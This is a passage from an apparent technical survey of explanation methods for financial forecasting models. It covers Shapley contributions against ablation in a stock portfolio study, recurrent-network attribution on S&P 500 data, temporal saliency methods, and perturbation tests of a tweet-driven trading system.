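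The choice of baseline also affects the signs of some contributions. The market's Sharpe ratio enters the calculation only when a group joins first, which happens in about one order in twenty. Each group's contribution is therefore lower by about a twentieth of the market's ratio, whatever the group contains, which is almost 0.04 for 2003 to 2021. Eleven groups had negative contributions in that period, and seven of them would turn positive if the no-information case counted as zero instead of 0.77. Momentum, Liquidity, Reversal and Ownership would stay negative.

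### Switching groups off

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also tried a much simpler calculation. They set every characteristic in one group to zero, its middle rank, left the other groups unchanged, and recorded how much alpha the portfolio lost. This is ablation, as in Gu and colleagues' first measure, but it uses out-of-sample portfolio performance instead of in-sample R². They compared alphas because ablation has no natural way to include a market baseline, and the market's alpha is zero by construction.

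The table compares the results for 13 of the 20 groups, in percentage points a year. The six-factor model adds momentum to Fama and French's five factors, and the q-factor model is a competing set of five factors.

| Group | Six-factor alpha: Shapley | Six-factor alpha: switched off | q-factor alpha: Shapley | q-factor alpha: switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.34 | 7.94 | 4.29 | 7.35 |
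| Momentum | 3.25 | 3.86 | 2.16 | 2.74 |
| Earnings | 2.72 | 3.39 | 2.02 | 2.88 |
| Profitability | 0.61 | 2.28 | −0.88 | 1.22 |
| Seasonal momentum | 2.38 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.66 |
| Financing | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| Investment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.95 | −0.23 |
| Sales | −0.18 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −0.63 |
| Liquidity | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Reversal | −0.32 | 0.40 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Volume | −0.43 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
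| Ownership | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| R&D | 0.42 | −0.58 | −0.03 | −0.78 |
| All 20 groups | 19.45 | 27.68 | 16.29 | 20.30 |

The two methods differ most for Risk, by 3.60 points on the six-factor alpha and 3.06 on the other alpha. They differ by 1.67 and 2.10 points for Profitability, and by 1.16 on both alphas for Financing. On the six-factor alpha, five groups (Volume, Liquidity, R&D, Reversal and Sales) have opposite signs under the two methods. The effects of switching off each group add up to 27.68 points, 8.23 more than the portfolio's alpha.

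Interactions can explain gaps like these. Switching a group off measures what it adds when it joins last, while the Shapley value averages over every place in the order. Suppose that group i is worth aᵢ by itself and that each pair of groups is worth an extra wᵢⱼ together. Then

Shapley value of i = aᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

effect of switching off i = aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The Shapley value splits the value of each interaction between the two inputs involved, while switching inputs off one at a time assigns the full value to each. In the trade between shares A and B, momentum alone is worth 2, sentiment alone is worth 0, and their interaction is worth −4. Switching each input off gives −2 for momentum and −4 for sentiment, a total of −6 for a trade that lost 2.

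By this reasoning, Risk has a positive net interaction with the other groups, possibly because a share's volatility helps the model judge how much to rely on its recent returns. Seasonal momentum and Investment have negative net interactions, since switching them off has a smaller effect than their Shapley values. That would happen if other groups carried some of the same information and could partly replace them. If all the interactions were between pairs of groups, they would contribute a net 8.23 points, more than two fifths of the portfolio's alpha. Some of that may come from the trading rule rather than the model, because a rule that reacts only when a share crosses into the top or bottom fifth creates interactions even between inputs that the model adds together.

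The methods also fill in missing inputs differently, one with zeros and the other with training data. The difference doesn't seem to matter much here, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues got similar results when they replaced a group's values with random draws from the training sample instead of zeros.

They conclude that the two methods often differ substantially, which is true of the individual figures, but the methods agree more closely on which groups matter most. Across the 20 groups, the two sets of six-factor figures have a correlation of 0.87, and their ranks have a correlation of 0.78. Both methods rank Risk first, Momentum second and Earnings third. Zeroing and squared slopes matched about as closely in Gu and colleagues' one-layer network. An owner could use either method to draw up a short list of important groups, but could not use either to report that Risk earned a particular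 number of points.

Some of the sign changes may be noise. Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2026) presented contributions estimated with 1 percent of the training observations as fill-in values, where the paper used 10 percent. Most contributions hardly changed. Risk's contribution to the Sharpe ratio went from 0.35 to 0.38, that of Sales from −0.04 to −0.02, and that of Ownership from −0.06 to −0.03. But Liquidity's contribution to the six-factor alpha went from −0.19 to 0.21, and that of the Valuation ratio group from 0.38 to −0.09. Liquidity is one of the five groups with opposite signs in the comparison, so its disagreement could disappear with a different sample of fill-in values. The gaps for Risk, Profitability and Financing are much too large to disappear this way.

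### Whether the Shapley version is worth its cost

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues prefer the SPPC because it has the properties of Shapley values, which they say makes it more accurate. The most useful of these properties is that the contributions sum to the total being explained. A fund can't use contributions that total 27.68 to show clients how its 19.45 points of alpha divide among data sources.

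Both methods have the other properties. When switching off is used, a group that the model ignores has no effect, interchangeable groups have equal effects, and if the owner adds two performance measures together, the effects on them add too. Switching off lacks only the property that the effects add up to the exact total, and having that property is not evidence that each effect is correct. An owner could scale all the switched-off effects down by 30 percent so that they added up to 19.45, but this would give no reason to think them more accurate.

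Testing the claim of greater accuracy would also require a known correct value. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare the two methods with each other, not with a simulated market in which they know what each group is worth. A switched-off effect is the result of a definite experiment that anyone with the model can repeat. The SPPC is a share calculated by a rule for fair division, and no single experiment would produce its value.

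An owner who relied on the SPPC could be misled about R&D. Setting the R&D characteristics to zero in the fitted models would have raised the six-factor alpha by 0.58 points, even though the group's SPPC on that alpha is 0.42, which looks like a reason to keep it. Sales has a negative contribution, yet setting its characteristics to zero would have lowered the six-factor alpha by 0.50 points, though it would have raised the q-factor alpha by 0.63. Of the two groups that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues single out as harmful, only Ownership is harmful by both methods on both alphas.

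Switching groups off also takes far less computing than the SPPC. With 20 groups, 588 months and about 2,000 shares a month, it takes about 23.5 million forecasts. The SPPC took about 176 trillion, because each of those needed 75,000 fill-in observations and 100 orders. That used 580 core-months of computing, or 48 years on a single processor core. Once the forecasts exist, calculating the SPPC for another performance measure takes almost no extra computing, and the 1 percent version cuts the work by a factor of ten. Even so, most owners should probably switch groups off first, and compute Shapley values only if they have to divide a total among data sources or compare the result with a market benchmark.

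### Inflation forecasts and loan defaults

The same approach works for forecasts that nobody trades on. In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, a study of US inflation forecasts, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) replace the portfolio measure with a forecasting loss such as squared error. They call the result the performance-based Shapley value. The values for all the inputs, plus the loss from a forecast that uses none of them, add up to the model's out-of-sample loss. A negative value means that the input reduced the loss.

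The PyPI documentation for their software has an example with simulated data, in which the target is the sum of three equally informative inputs plus noise. A linear regression and a random forest each forecast the target one day ahead for 400 days. Without inputs, the forest's root mean squared error is 2.106. The three inputs reduce it by 0.351, 0.326 and 0.297, leaving 1.131.

Results for single days can be very different. On the second day of the test, the third input raised the forest's forecast by 0.98, more than either of the other inputs changed it. The forecast was 0.69 and the outcome was slightly below zero, so this input also increased the squared error the most, by 0.69. Its Shapley value for the forecast alone would have been the same if the outcome had been 2.

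The example also shows that results from short periods can be misleading. The third input increased the regression's typical error by 0.317 over the first ten days but reduced it by 0.371 over all 400 days, even though the simulation makes the input equally informative every day. Ten days is an extreme case, but each 60-month window in the portfolio study contains only 60 returns, so short samples could also explain some of the changes of sign there.

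Borup and colleagues also propose a model accordance score, which compares two rankings of a model's inputs. One ranks them by their importance to the in-sample forecasts, averaged over all the refits, and the other by their performance-based Shapley values. A high score means that the inputs the model relied on most were also the ones that helped most. In the software example, the three inputs rank in the same order on both lists over the full test period, giving a score of 1.0 with a p-value of 0.021, according to the documentation on GitHub. Two random orders of three inputs would match one time in six. The reported p-value is lower because it is close to one in 48, the chance of a match if each input is also equally likely to help or to hurt. A model's owner could use the score to check a chart of SHAP values before using the chart to judge which data are useful.

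Borup and colleagues found more discrepancies between an input's importance and its contribution to accuracy in the real inflation forecasts than in the simulated ones. They used simulations to examine three possible causes. One is overfitting, where the model relies on a pattern that appeared in the training data by chance. Another is a structural break, a lasting change in how an input relates to inflation, which can make relying on that input harmful even if the original relationship was real. The third is a change in how much an input varies. An input that barely moved during training will seem unimportant, but if it later becomes volatile, it can make the forecasts much better or much worse.

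*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) provides independent support from credit scoring. It used Shapley values to divide the accuracy of a model that predicts car loan defaults among its features. Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays. A few features accounted for a surprisingly large part of the accuracy, and the features that contributed most to it were not always those with the largest SHAP values for individual borrowers.

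### Removing inputs that hurt

Jo and Kim found that some predictors consistently made portfolios of American shares worse, and that removing them improved risk-adjusted returns. They also found that much of the apparent success of conventional models comes from microcaps, very small companies whose shares are expensive to trade. They recommend measuring the importance of predictors out of sample, by economic criteria, with microcaps excluded.

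The portfolio study meets part of this standard. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues excluded companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange from the portfolio but kept them in the training data. An average training sample had about 750,000 observations over 156 months, or 4,800 companies a month, while only about 2,000 companies were eligible for the portfolio. The model therefore learned mostly from companies that the portfolio could not hold. Risk signals are valuable in both studies, but the results for liquidity differ. Jo and Kim place it among the most important signals, whereas it added only 0.02 to the Sharpe ratio in the portfolio study.

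Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest, as future work, dropping any predictor whose contribution over the previous 60 months or so was negative. Their own results give some reason to doubt this rule. Momentum and Reversal both contributed positively from 1973 to 2002 and negatively afterwards, so a model's owner who judged them on that whole record at the start of 2003 would have kept both. A 60-month window would react faster, but it would also drop more good predictors after a run of bad luck.

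A negative contribution also doesn't show what would happen if the owner retrained the model without the input. The SPPC and switching off both leave the fitted model unchanged, whereas a retrained model might get the same information from another group. Hué and colleagues avoid retraining because a model fitted to fewer inputs can suffer from omitted variables and is no longer the model they set out to explain. That is a good reason when the aim is explanation, but an owner deciding whether to cancel a data subscription needs to retrain without the data and compare the two models over a period that wasn't used to choose what to drop.

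## Recurrent networks on S&P 500 shares: importance across time

The models of Gu and colleagues and of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues take one value of each characteristic per month. A recurrent network takes a sequence of days, so the model's owner needs to know which days matter as well as which features. In *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series Data*, Freeborough and van Zyl (2022) applied ablation, permutation, added noise and integrated gradients to three recurrent networks, and called the results complementary. They used daily values of the S&P 500 index, not of individual shares. The full methods are in Freeborough's dissertation, *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* (2022).

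### Three networks and four methods

A plain recurrent network (RNN) reads the days in order and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information from one day to the next. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds a separate memory and three gates, which control how much of the memory to erase, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to pass on. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler version with two gates and no separate memory.

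The data cover 9,197 trading days from December 1984 to May 2021. The six features for each day are the opening, highest, lowest, closing and adjusted closing prices, and trading volume. Freeborough removed the trend, rescaled the data and trained each network to forecast the closing price seven days ahead from the latest 92 days, or 552 inputs. On the last 200 days, the average error was 1.83 percent for the RNN and 1.81 percent for the other two networks. A forecast that repeated the latest price might do about as well, since with a daily volatility of 1 percent, the index moves by about 2 percent over seven days on average.

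| Method | What changes | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One feature on one day becomes its average over the preceding days | Each feature on each day |
| Added noise | All six features on one day rise by 1 percent | Each day |
| Permutation | Random earlier values replace all of one feature's values | Each feature |
| Integrated gradients | The whole window moves from running averages to its actual values | Each feature on each day |

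Despite its name, the noise test uses no random numbers, because the increase is always exactly 1 percent. For such a small change, the result is close to gradient times input, summed over the day's six features, so the test resembles an attribution more than a stress test. A day can score near zero if its features push the forecast in opposite directions.

### Where the results agreed and where they parted

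Importance was highest at the end of the window in all three methods that score days. It was highest in the last three days under ablation and added noise, and the largest integrated-gradients scores were in the last six. The three methods that score features all ranked volume last. In the permutation test, volume accounted for 1.7 percent of the importance in the RNN and 3.4 and 4.7 percent in the two gated networks, while each price accounted for between 14 and 24 percent.

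The differences among the prices' scores mean less. An index's adjusted close is normally identical to its close, because the adjustment is for dividends and share splits, which an index does not have. The difference between the RNN's scores of 24.1 percent for the adjusted close and 19.8 percent for the close would then reflect how training happened to divide the weight between two copies of the same series.

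Shuffling all the features together changed the GRU's forecasts by 22 percent more than the sum of the effects of shuffling each one separately. The gap was 2 percent for the LSTM and zero for the RNN. Freeborough reasonably concludes that the GRU combines features in a non-linear way, since in a linear model separate effects can cancel when combined but can't exceed their sum. To get percentages that sum to 100, Freeborough regressed the errors on indicators for the shuffled feature. Without a constant term, such a regression returns each feature's average error, so it doesn't account for the interactions.

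For days further back in the window, the methods gave different results. In the GRU, ablation placed most of the unimportant inputs between days 4 and 38 of the window, while the noise test placed them between days 23 and 35 and showed importance rising again on the first three days. In the LSTM, ablation found almost no importance before day 78, whereas integrated gradients showed importance fading gradually further back in time.

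### Whether disagreement could have counted against a method

Only ablation and integrated gradients score the same things, so their conflicting results on the LSTM were the best opportunity to use one method as evidence against the other. Freeborough instead attributed the conflict to the network, suggesting that it could retain information from distant days but discarded it to improve its forecasts. If conflicts can be explained this way, no pair of results could have shown either method to be wrong. The study had no inputs of known importance and no random ranking for comparison.

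In the dissertation, Freeborough interprets the results as support for the standard view that plain RNNs can't retain information for long and LSTMs can. But Freeborough also notes that the RNN showed greater retention than the LSTM in the ablation and noise tests, which is the opposite of what that view predicts.

The LSTM conflict may simply result from limited numerical precision. Both charts use logarithmic scales, on which tiny influences remain visible. Neural-network software usually stores forecasts to about seven significant digits, so ablation would show an effect too small to change those digits as zero, while a slope can be far smaller and still register. If so, both methods indicate that the old days hardly mattered, but only the slopes could show how small their influence was.

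Replacing days 1 to 77 all at once and rerunning the LSTM would have helped to settle whether the distant past affected its forecasts. Freeborough changed one value at a time, arguing that the effect of changing any longer stretch could be worked out from the single-day effects. That holds only if the single-day effects sum to the combined effect, and the GRU's 22 percent gap suggests that they don't.

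Freeborough suggests that the GRU's recovery on the first three days occurs because the market's strength at the start of a financial quarter is informative, but this explanation is also inadequate. The 92-day window excludes weekends, so it covers more than four months, and it moves forward every day, so its first day can fall anywhere in a quarter. The network starts each window with an empty hidden state, which could make the first few inputs unusual whatever the market was doing.

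### Overlapping days and fading slopes

Changing one day at a time can miss the effect of a long stretch of days because neighbouring days carry much of the same information. Suppose momentum in the two-input model is the sum of two half-month returns, each equal to 1 today. Total momentum is still 2, sentiment is 0.5 and the forecast is 2. Setting either half to zero leaves momentum at 1, which is enough to reach the cap, so the forecast falls only to 1.5. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to 1, half of the joint effect of 2. Permutation has another problem with sequences, because shuffling destroys the order of the days and produces price paths that never occur.

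Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, deal with overlap by computing a Shapley value for each feature on each day. Like Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, they add the inputs one at a time in random order, but they score each step by the change in squared error. They then repeat this in reverse order and average the two results. For a linear model, one order and its reverse give the exact values. In the index study, one order would take 553 forecasts per window. Like the performance-based values of Borup and colleagues, the results explain the accuracy of past forecasts, not today's forecast itself.

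Zhao and colleagues tested this on an LSTM, a Transformer (a network that can draw directly on any day in the window) and a linear model, using climate, electrical-equipment and daily exchange-rate data. When they replaced inputs with their means in order of importance, Shapley rankings were better than one-at-a-time scores at identifying the inputs whose replacement hurt the forecasts most. They also found that recent days were not consistently more important across the three kinds of model, so the pattern in the index networks may not be a general property of forecasting models.

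Slopes have another problem, which comes from the way a recurrent network passes information forward. The slope of the forecast with respect to day t is a product with one factor for every later day:

∂f/∂xₜ = ∂f/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} × … × ∂h_{t+1}/∂hₜ) × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

where h is the hidden state and T is the last day. If the factors are typically below 1, the product shrinks toward zero for early days. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that this can still happen in an LSTM, although its gates are meant to prevent it. They reduce each factor to approximately

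oₜ × (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) × kₜ

where c is the memory, o is the gate that passes it on, and k is the forget gate, the fraction of the memory kept. This probably overstates the fading, since the memory also passes directly from day to day, and on that path only k shrinks the slope. Even so, a network that keeps 90 percent of its memory each day has 0.007 percent left after 91 days. One that keeps 99 percent has 40 percent left.

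A faded slope may correctly describe a network that has lost the information from the early days. Ismail and colleagues provide evidence of both this case and a real failure of explanation. They trained LSTMs to sort artificial sequences of 100 steps into two classes, placing the informative signal in a different part of the sequence each time. With the signal in the first 30 steps, the slopes missed it completely, but the LSTM had not learned to use it and was right only 53.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

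When the signal was between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM was 98.6 percent accurate, but the slopes still had no measurable overlap with the informative inputs. The LSTM must have used the middle of the sequence to be this accurate. The overlap was probably missing because each input there had a very small slope, even though many of them together determined the answer. Anyone who looked only at the slopes would have concluded that the middle of the sequence was irrelevant. To address this, Ismail and colleagues changed the network to give each step direct access to earlier inputs. This raised accuracy to 100 percent wherever the signal was and improved the overlap, though only to between 0.10 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

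### Important times and important features

A year later, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran the kind of test missing from the index study. They built 70 artificial data sets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps, and chose which values would be informative. They compared ten explanation methods, including slopes, integrated gradients, ablation, permutation and Shapley sampling, with a random ranking on LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers. The task was again classification. The reported results come from models with at least 95 percent accuracy, so poor scores can't be blamed on models that had learned nothing.

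Most methods identified the important time steps but not the important features. If one feature was important at a given step, they tended to give high scores to nearly all features at that step. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, removing the inputs that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy no more clearly than removing inputs at random.

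For the index networks, this means the agreement about recent days deserves more confidence than any ranking of features within a day. Agreement among methods is still weak evidence by itself, since methods from both families made the same mistake.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-stage remedy, temporal saliency rescaling. The first stage sets all the features at one time step to zero, recomputes the map of importance scores, and uses the size of the change as the time step's relevance score. For time steps that score above a threshold, the second stage does the same with individual features. The final importance of an input is its time score multiplied by its feature score.

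The remedy helped only moderately. On a convolutional network, it raised the combined precision and recall of simple slopes from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal was always in the same place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the signal moved. It is also slow, because it must compute a new set of scores for each masked time and feature.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, adapted the idea to forecasting models and made it much cheaper. Their windowed version measures the change in the forecast itself, so it doesn't need a second explanation method. For feature j at lag l, the score is

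φⱼₗ = |f(X) − f(X without all features at l)| × |f(X) − f(X without j at l)|

where "without" means replaced by random values. On four forecasting networks it took between 2 and 6 minutes, while the original method took between 3 and 17 hours.

Every feature on the same day has the same first factor, so the rescaling can't change the order of features within a day, which comes entirely from ordinary ablation. The method improves the comparison between days. The product also has no natural unit, so an owner can't report it as a share of the forecast or as the effect of a change.

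Islam and Fox tested WinTSR on electricity use, road traffic and hospital deaths, none of which are financial data. They had no known answers to compare against, so they replaced the 5 to 15 percent of inputs rated most important and measured how far the output moved. For a recurrent network on the electricity data, WinTSR scored 12.7, integrated gradients 11.8, ablation 11.0 and permutation 7.9. For a Transformer, integrated gradients did better than WinTSR (16.1 against 12.7). But when Islam and Fox kept only the top inputs and replaced the rest, integrated gradients did worst of all eleven methods on that model. WinTSR ranked first overall on each data set and plain ablation second, so an owner who already uses ablation would gain only modestly by switching to WinTSR.

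### Whether perturbation methods agree with one another

*Validation, Robustness, and Accuracy of Perturbation-Based Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (Wang, 2024) proposes to test whether different perturbation methods rank the inputs of a single time-series model in the same order. The methods are ablation, occlusion (which masks whole regions of the input) and the Morris method, which moves one input by a small step and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. The data are COVID-19 cases in 3,142 US counties, with the population shares of eight age groups as features. Wang plans to compare the rankings by Spearman correlation, repeat the comparison on five networks, and check the rankings against reported cases by age. The proposal gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the rankings agree.

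The closest evidence comes from Islam and Fox, who tested ablation, permutation and a form of occlusion on the same five networks for electricity and traffic. Ablation scored better than the other two in all ten cases, whether they removed the top inputs or kept only those. The scores would have been nearly equal if the three methods had ranked the same inputs highest, so their top inputs seem to differ. These scores don't measure how much the full rankings differ.

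### Following slopes through time

Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, avoid altered data altogether. They object that replacing or shuffling values mixes the distant past with the present and combines unrelated price levels and calm and volatile periods. Their alternative is to compute the slope wᵢₜ for each input i at every date t, together with an intercept:

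bₜ = f(xₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢₜxᵢₜ

The slopes and intercept form a linear model that exactly reproduces the network's forecast at that date, and the owner can plot both as time series. In the two-input model with m = 3 and s = 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 and 3, the forecast is 2.5 and the intercept is −0.5. As momentum rises further, the intercept keeps falling, a sign that the slopes alone don't account for the forecast.

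Their main application forecasts the next day's Bitcoin return from the previous six daily returns. The network is feedforward, with 100 neurons in one hidden layer, so its slopes don't pass through a long recurrent chain and fade. Wildi and Hadji Misheva trained it 100 times from different random starting values. The slopes varied considerably between networks, but their averages were almost constant over time and almost equal across the six lags. The average forecast was approximately

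0.0015 + 0.065 × (sum of the last six returns)

That is a simple moving-average rule, extracted from networks with 801 parameters each. An owner can check the explanation by comparing the rule's output with the networks' average forecast. But the rule describes only the average, and a single network could have quite different slopes. Freeborough describes one trained network of each type, so some of the finer patterns in the index study may also depend on the random initialization.

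Wildi and Hadji Misheva also used the small remaining movements in the slopes as a warning signal. Their rule sold Bitcoin whenever the average slope for the sixth lag was in the lowest seventh of its values over the previous 100 days. Bitcoin's average return on the days after these signals was −0.509 percent, compared with 0.142 percent over all days. The share of positive returns was similar (51.1 percent after a signal, 52.2 percent overall), so the difference came from the size of the losses. The test period of about three and a half years would contain roughly 180 signals. With Bitcoin's daily volatility at around 4 percent, the standard error of the average return after a signal is about 0.3 percentage points, so the result is promising but uncertain.

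On the S&P 500, the same kind of network generally failed to beat holding the index, though the slopes again resembled a simple linear rule. Wildi and Hadji Misheva also trained the networks on prices instead of returns, but could not interpret how the slopes then drifted over time. They advise against using price data with such networks and suggest that slopes like these should make an owner distrust the forecasts.

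## A share-trading system tested with altered inputs

Wildi and Hadji Misheva followed a network's slopes through time to avoid altering its data. Slopes can also help choose which data to alter. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) used them to test a complete share-trading system, from the incoming data to the profit on each trade.

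### From tweets to trades

Deza and colleagues picked eight companies at random from the S&P 500, among them Charter Communications, Autodesk and BorgWarner, and collected tweets about each from January 2016 to January 2021. The number of tweets ranged from 16,500 for Diamondback Energy to 1.2 million for Hasbro. FinBERT, a language model trained to recognise sentiment in financial text, gave each tweet positive, neutral and negative scores. For each trading day, Deza and colleagues condensed the tweets from the 24 hours before the market opened (72 hours on Mondays) into 13 features, such as the average positive score, the percentage of negative tweets and the average number of likes.

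The forecasting model is DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution instead of a single number. Here it forecasts the log of the ratio of a share's closing price to its opening price, which is roughly the day's return. The distribution's parameters are the mean μ, the spread σ, and ν, which determines how common extreme returns are.

A trading rule then turns the forecast into a decision. The loose rule buys at the open whenever the forecast return is zero or more, and sells at the close. The strict rule buys only if the forecast is at least one standard deviation above the average of recent actual returns. Deza and colleagues also ran versions that vary the bet size according to the rule's past record, but the results below are for the two plain rules.

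### How the algorithm alters the inputs

The system's owner first chooses one parameter of the forecast distribution, such as the mean, and a direction, up or down. The owner also sets a step size ε and a number of passes. In each pass, the algorithm goes through every day of the forecast and, for each of those, every past day in the input. For each pair of days it does the following:

1. It computes the slope of the chosen parameter with respect to each feature on that past day, using the inputs as altered so far.
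2. It picks the feature with the steepest slope, whether positive or negative.
3. It checks that the feature is within its historical range. If not, it tries the feature with the next steepest slope.
4. It moves the feature by ε in whichever direction pushes the parameter the chosen way.

The fourth step is

x ← x + d · sign(∂θ/∂x) · ε

where θ is the chosen parameter and d is +1 for up and −1 for down. After the last pass, the owner runs the model on the altered inputs and applies the trading rule to the new forecast.

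Suppose the owner of the two-input model wants to lower today's forecast of 2 percent by changing one input at a time in steps of 0.1. The slope is 0.5 for momentum and 2 for sentiment, so the algorithm lowers sentiment to 0.4 and the forecast falls to 1.8. After ten steps, sentiment is −0.5 and the forecast is 0. Sentiment has never been below −0.5, so the algorithm now has to use momentum, whose slope has changed from 0.5 to −0.5 because momentum amplifies bad news as well as good. It raises momentum to 2.1, which lowers the forecast to −0.05. If the owner had relied on the original slopes, they would have lowered momentum instead, and the forecast would have risen.

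The method uses the slopes only to choose how to change the inputs. The explanation is the model's forecast for the changed inputs, which the owner can confirm by running the model again. If the slopes pointed to a feature that hardly mattered, the test would be less severe, but the reported forecast would still be what the model computes for those inputs. A saliency map lacks this safeguard because it reports only the slopes.

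Deza and colleagues also use the algorithm's choices to judge which features matter. They report that, across several companies, the algorithm mostly changed positive-sentiment features to widen the spread and negative-sentiment features to narrow it. This is surprising, since the second step ignores direction and both searches must start with the same feature. The difference can only have developed later, as the two sets of inputs moved apart or reached the limits of their ranges. The choices also provide little information about timing, because the algorithm changes a feature on every past day, including days on which all the slopes are close to zero. Like gradient saliency, the choices depend on the features' units.

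### Forecast errors and trading returns

The table gives the results for two of the shares. The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the forecasts, and the returns are totals over the test period.

| Alteration | Autodesk: change in error (%) | Autodesk: loose rule (%) | Autodesk: strict rule (%) | BorgWarner: change in error (%) | BorgWarner: loose rule (%) | BorgWarner: strict rule (%) |
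|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −11.3 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Mean up | +20.0 | −8.5 | −6.6 | +10.1 | −4.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean down | +4.7 | −8.1 | −4.9 | +2.9 | −4.1 | 6.3 |
| Spread up | +1.2 | −6.9 | −2.3 | +0.6 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Spread down | +3.1 | −11.8 | 10.3 | +1.9 | −9.6 | 6.4 |
| ν up | +5.9 | −16.8 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |
| ν down | +4.3 | −12.4 | 3.1 | +16.9 | −6.0 | 5.4 |

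Deza and colleagues write that shifting the mean changed Autodesk's error by 10.2 percent on average, while shifting the spread changed it by 0.21 percent. However, the errors they list give average changes of 12.4 and 2.2 percent. Shifting the mean still has the larger effect, but by a factor of about six instead of almost fifty.

They explain the gap by pointing out that RMSE depends only on the mean of the forecast. Any effect of "shifting the spread" on the error must therefore be a side effect. The same 13 features determine all three parameters, so altering them to widen the spread also moves the mean. For BorgWarner, lowering ν raised the error by 16.9 percent, more than shifting the mean did. This test therefore can't isolate how the trading rule responds to an uncertain forecast. It would be better to change the spread directly and leave the mean alone.

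For Charter Communications, trades became more frequent and less profitable on average when the algorithm pushed the forecast mean up. Under the loose rule, trading rose from 40.0 to 74.7 percent of days, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32 to 0.17 percent. Under the strict rule, trading rose from 7.4 to 26.3 percent of days, and the average return fell from 0.73 to 0.27 percent. The trading percentages fit a 95-day period, so the number of trades rose from 38 to 71 under the loose rule and from 7 to 25 under the strict one.

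Although the return per trade was lower, Charter's total return under the loose rule fell only from 12.2 to 11.5 percent, so the 33 extra trades roughly broke even as a group. Deza and colleagues say that the new trades usually lost money. That may be true, but the gains on the others nearly made up for the losses. Deza and colleagues count each trade's return as the price change from open to close, without trading costs. If each trade cost 0.1 percent, the total returns would be 8.4 and 4.4 percent, and the altered tweets would have cut the profit by almost half.

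The strict rule's results for Charter on the altered inputs are inconsistent. Twenty-five trades averaging 0.27 percent would add up to about 6.8 percent, more than the 5.1 percent the rule earned on the original inputs, but the full table of results gives a total of −0.4 percent. It is unclear from the published figures whether altering the inputs increased the rule's profit or led to a small loss.

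Altering the inputs usually lowered the return. Across the 48 combinations of eight shares and their alterations, the loose rule's return fell in 39 and rose in nine. The strict rule's return fell in 29, rose in 13 and stayed the same in six. In the most striking exception, narrowing the spread raised Autodesk's return under the strict rule from 2.2 to 10.3 percent, even though the forecasts became less accurate.

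### Why a threshold separates forecast error from loss

A trading rule with a threshold uses little of the information in a forecast. Suppose the owner of the two-input model buys whenever the forecast is at least 1 percent, and the share then returns 3 percent. The table shows how the forecast changes as sentiment falls and momentum stays at 2.

| Sentiment | Forecast (%) | Forecast error | Profit (%) |
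|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

The error doubles without affecting the profit, and then a further increase of 0.2 removes the profit entirely. Whether crossing the threshold helps or hurts depends on how the share price moves next. If the price had fallen by 1 percent, the last row would show the best result, because the owner would have avoided a loss.

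Deza and colleagues widened the spread of the trading system's forecasts for BorgWarner, using three step sizes. With the smallest step, the strict rule still made nine trades with an average return of 0.8 percent. With the middle step, it made ten trades and the average return fell to 0.49 percent. One added trade that lost about 2.3 percent would explain that drop. With the largest step, it made 18 trades with an average return of 0.15 percent. For Xilinx, lowering the mean of the forecasts raised their average percentage error by about a third, but the strict rule's total return stayed at 1.7 percent.

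A saliency map of the forecast doesn't show how far the forecast is from the threshold or what the share did afterwards. Computing slopes of the profit instead wouldn't help. As Deza and colleagues point out, profit is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Their algorithm therefore targets the forecast, and the trading rule is run afterwards.

Shapley values of the forecast have a similar weakness. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three inputs, all equal to 1, and a system that acts when its score is at least 1. The score is

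A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22

The Shapley values from a baseline of zero are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ ranks first. But A₃ can't affect the decision. If either of the other inputs is present, the score reaches 1 without it, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

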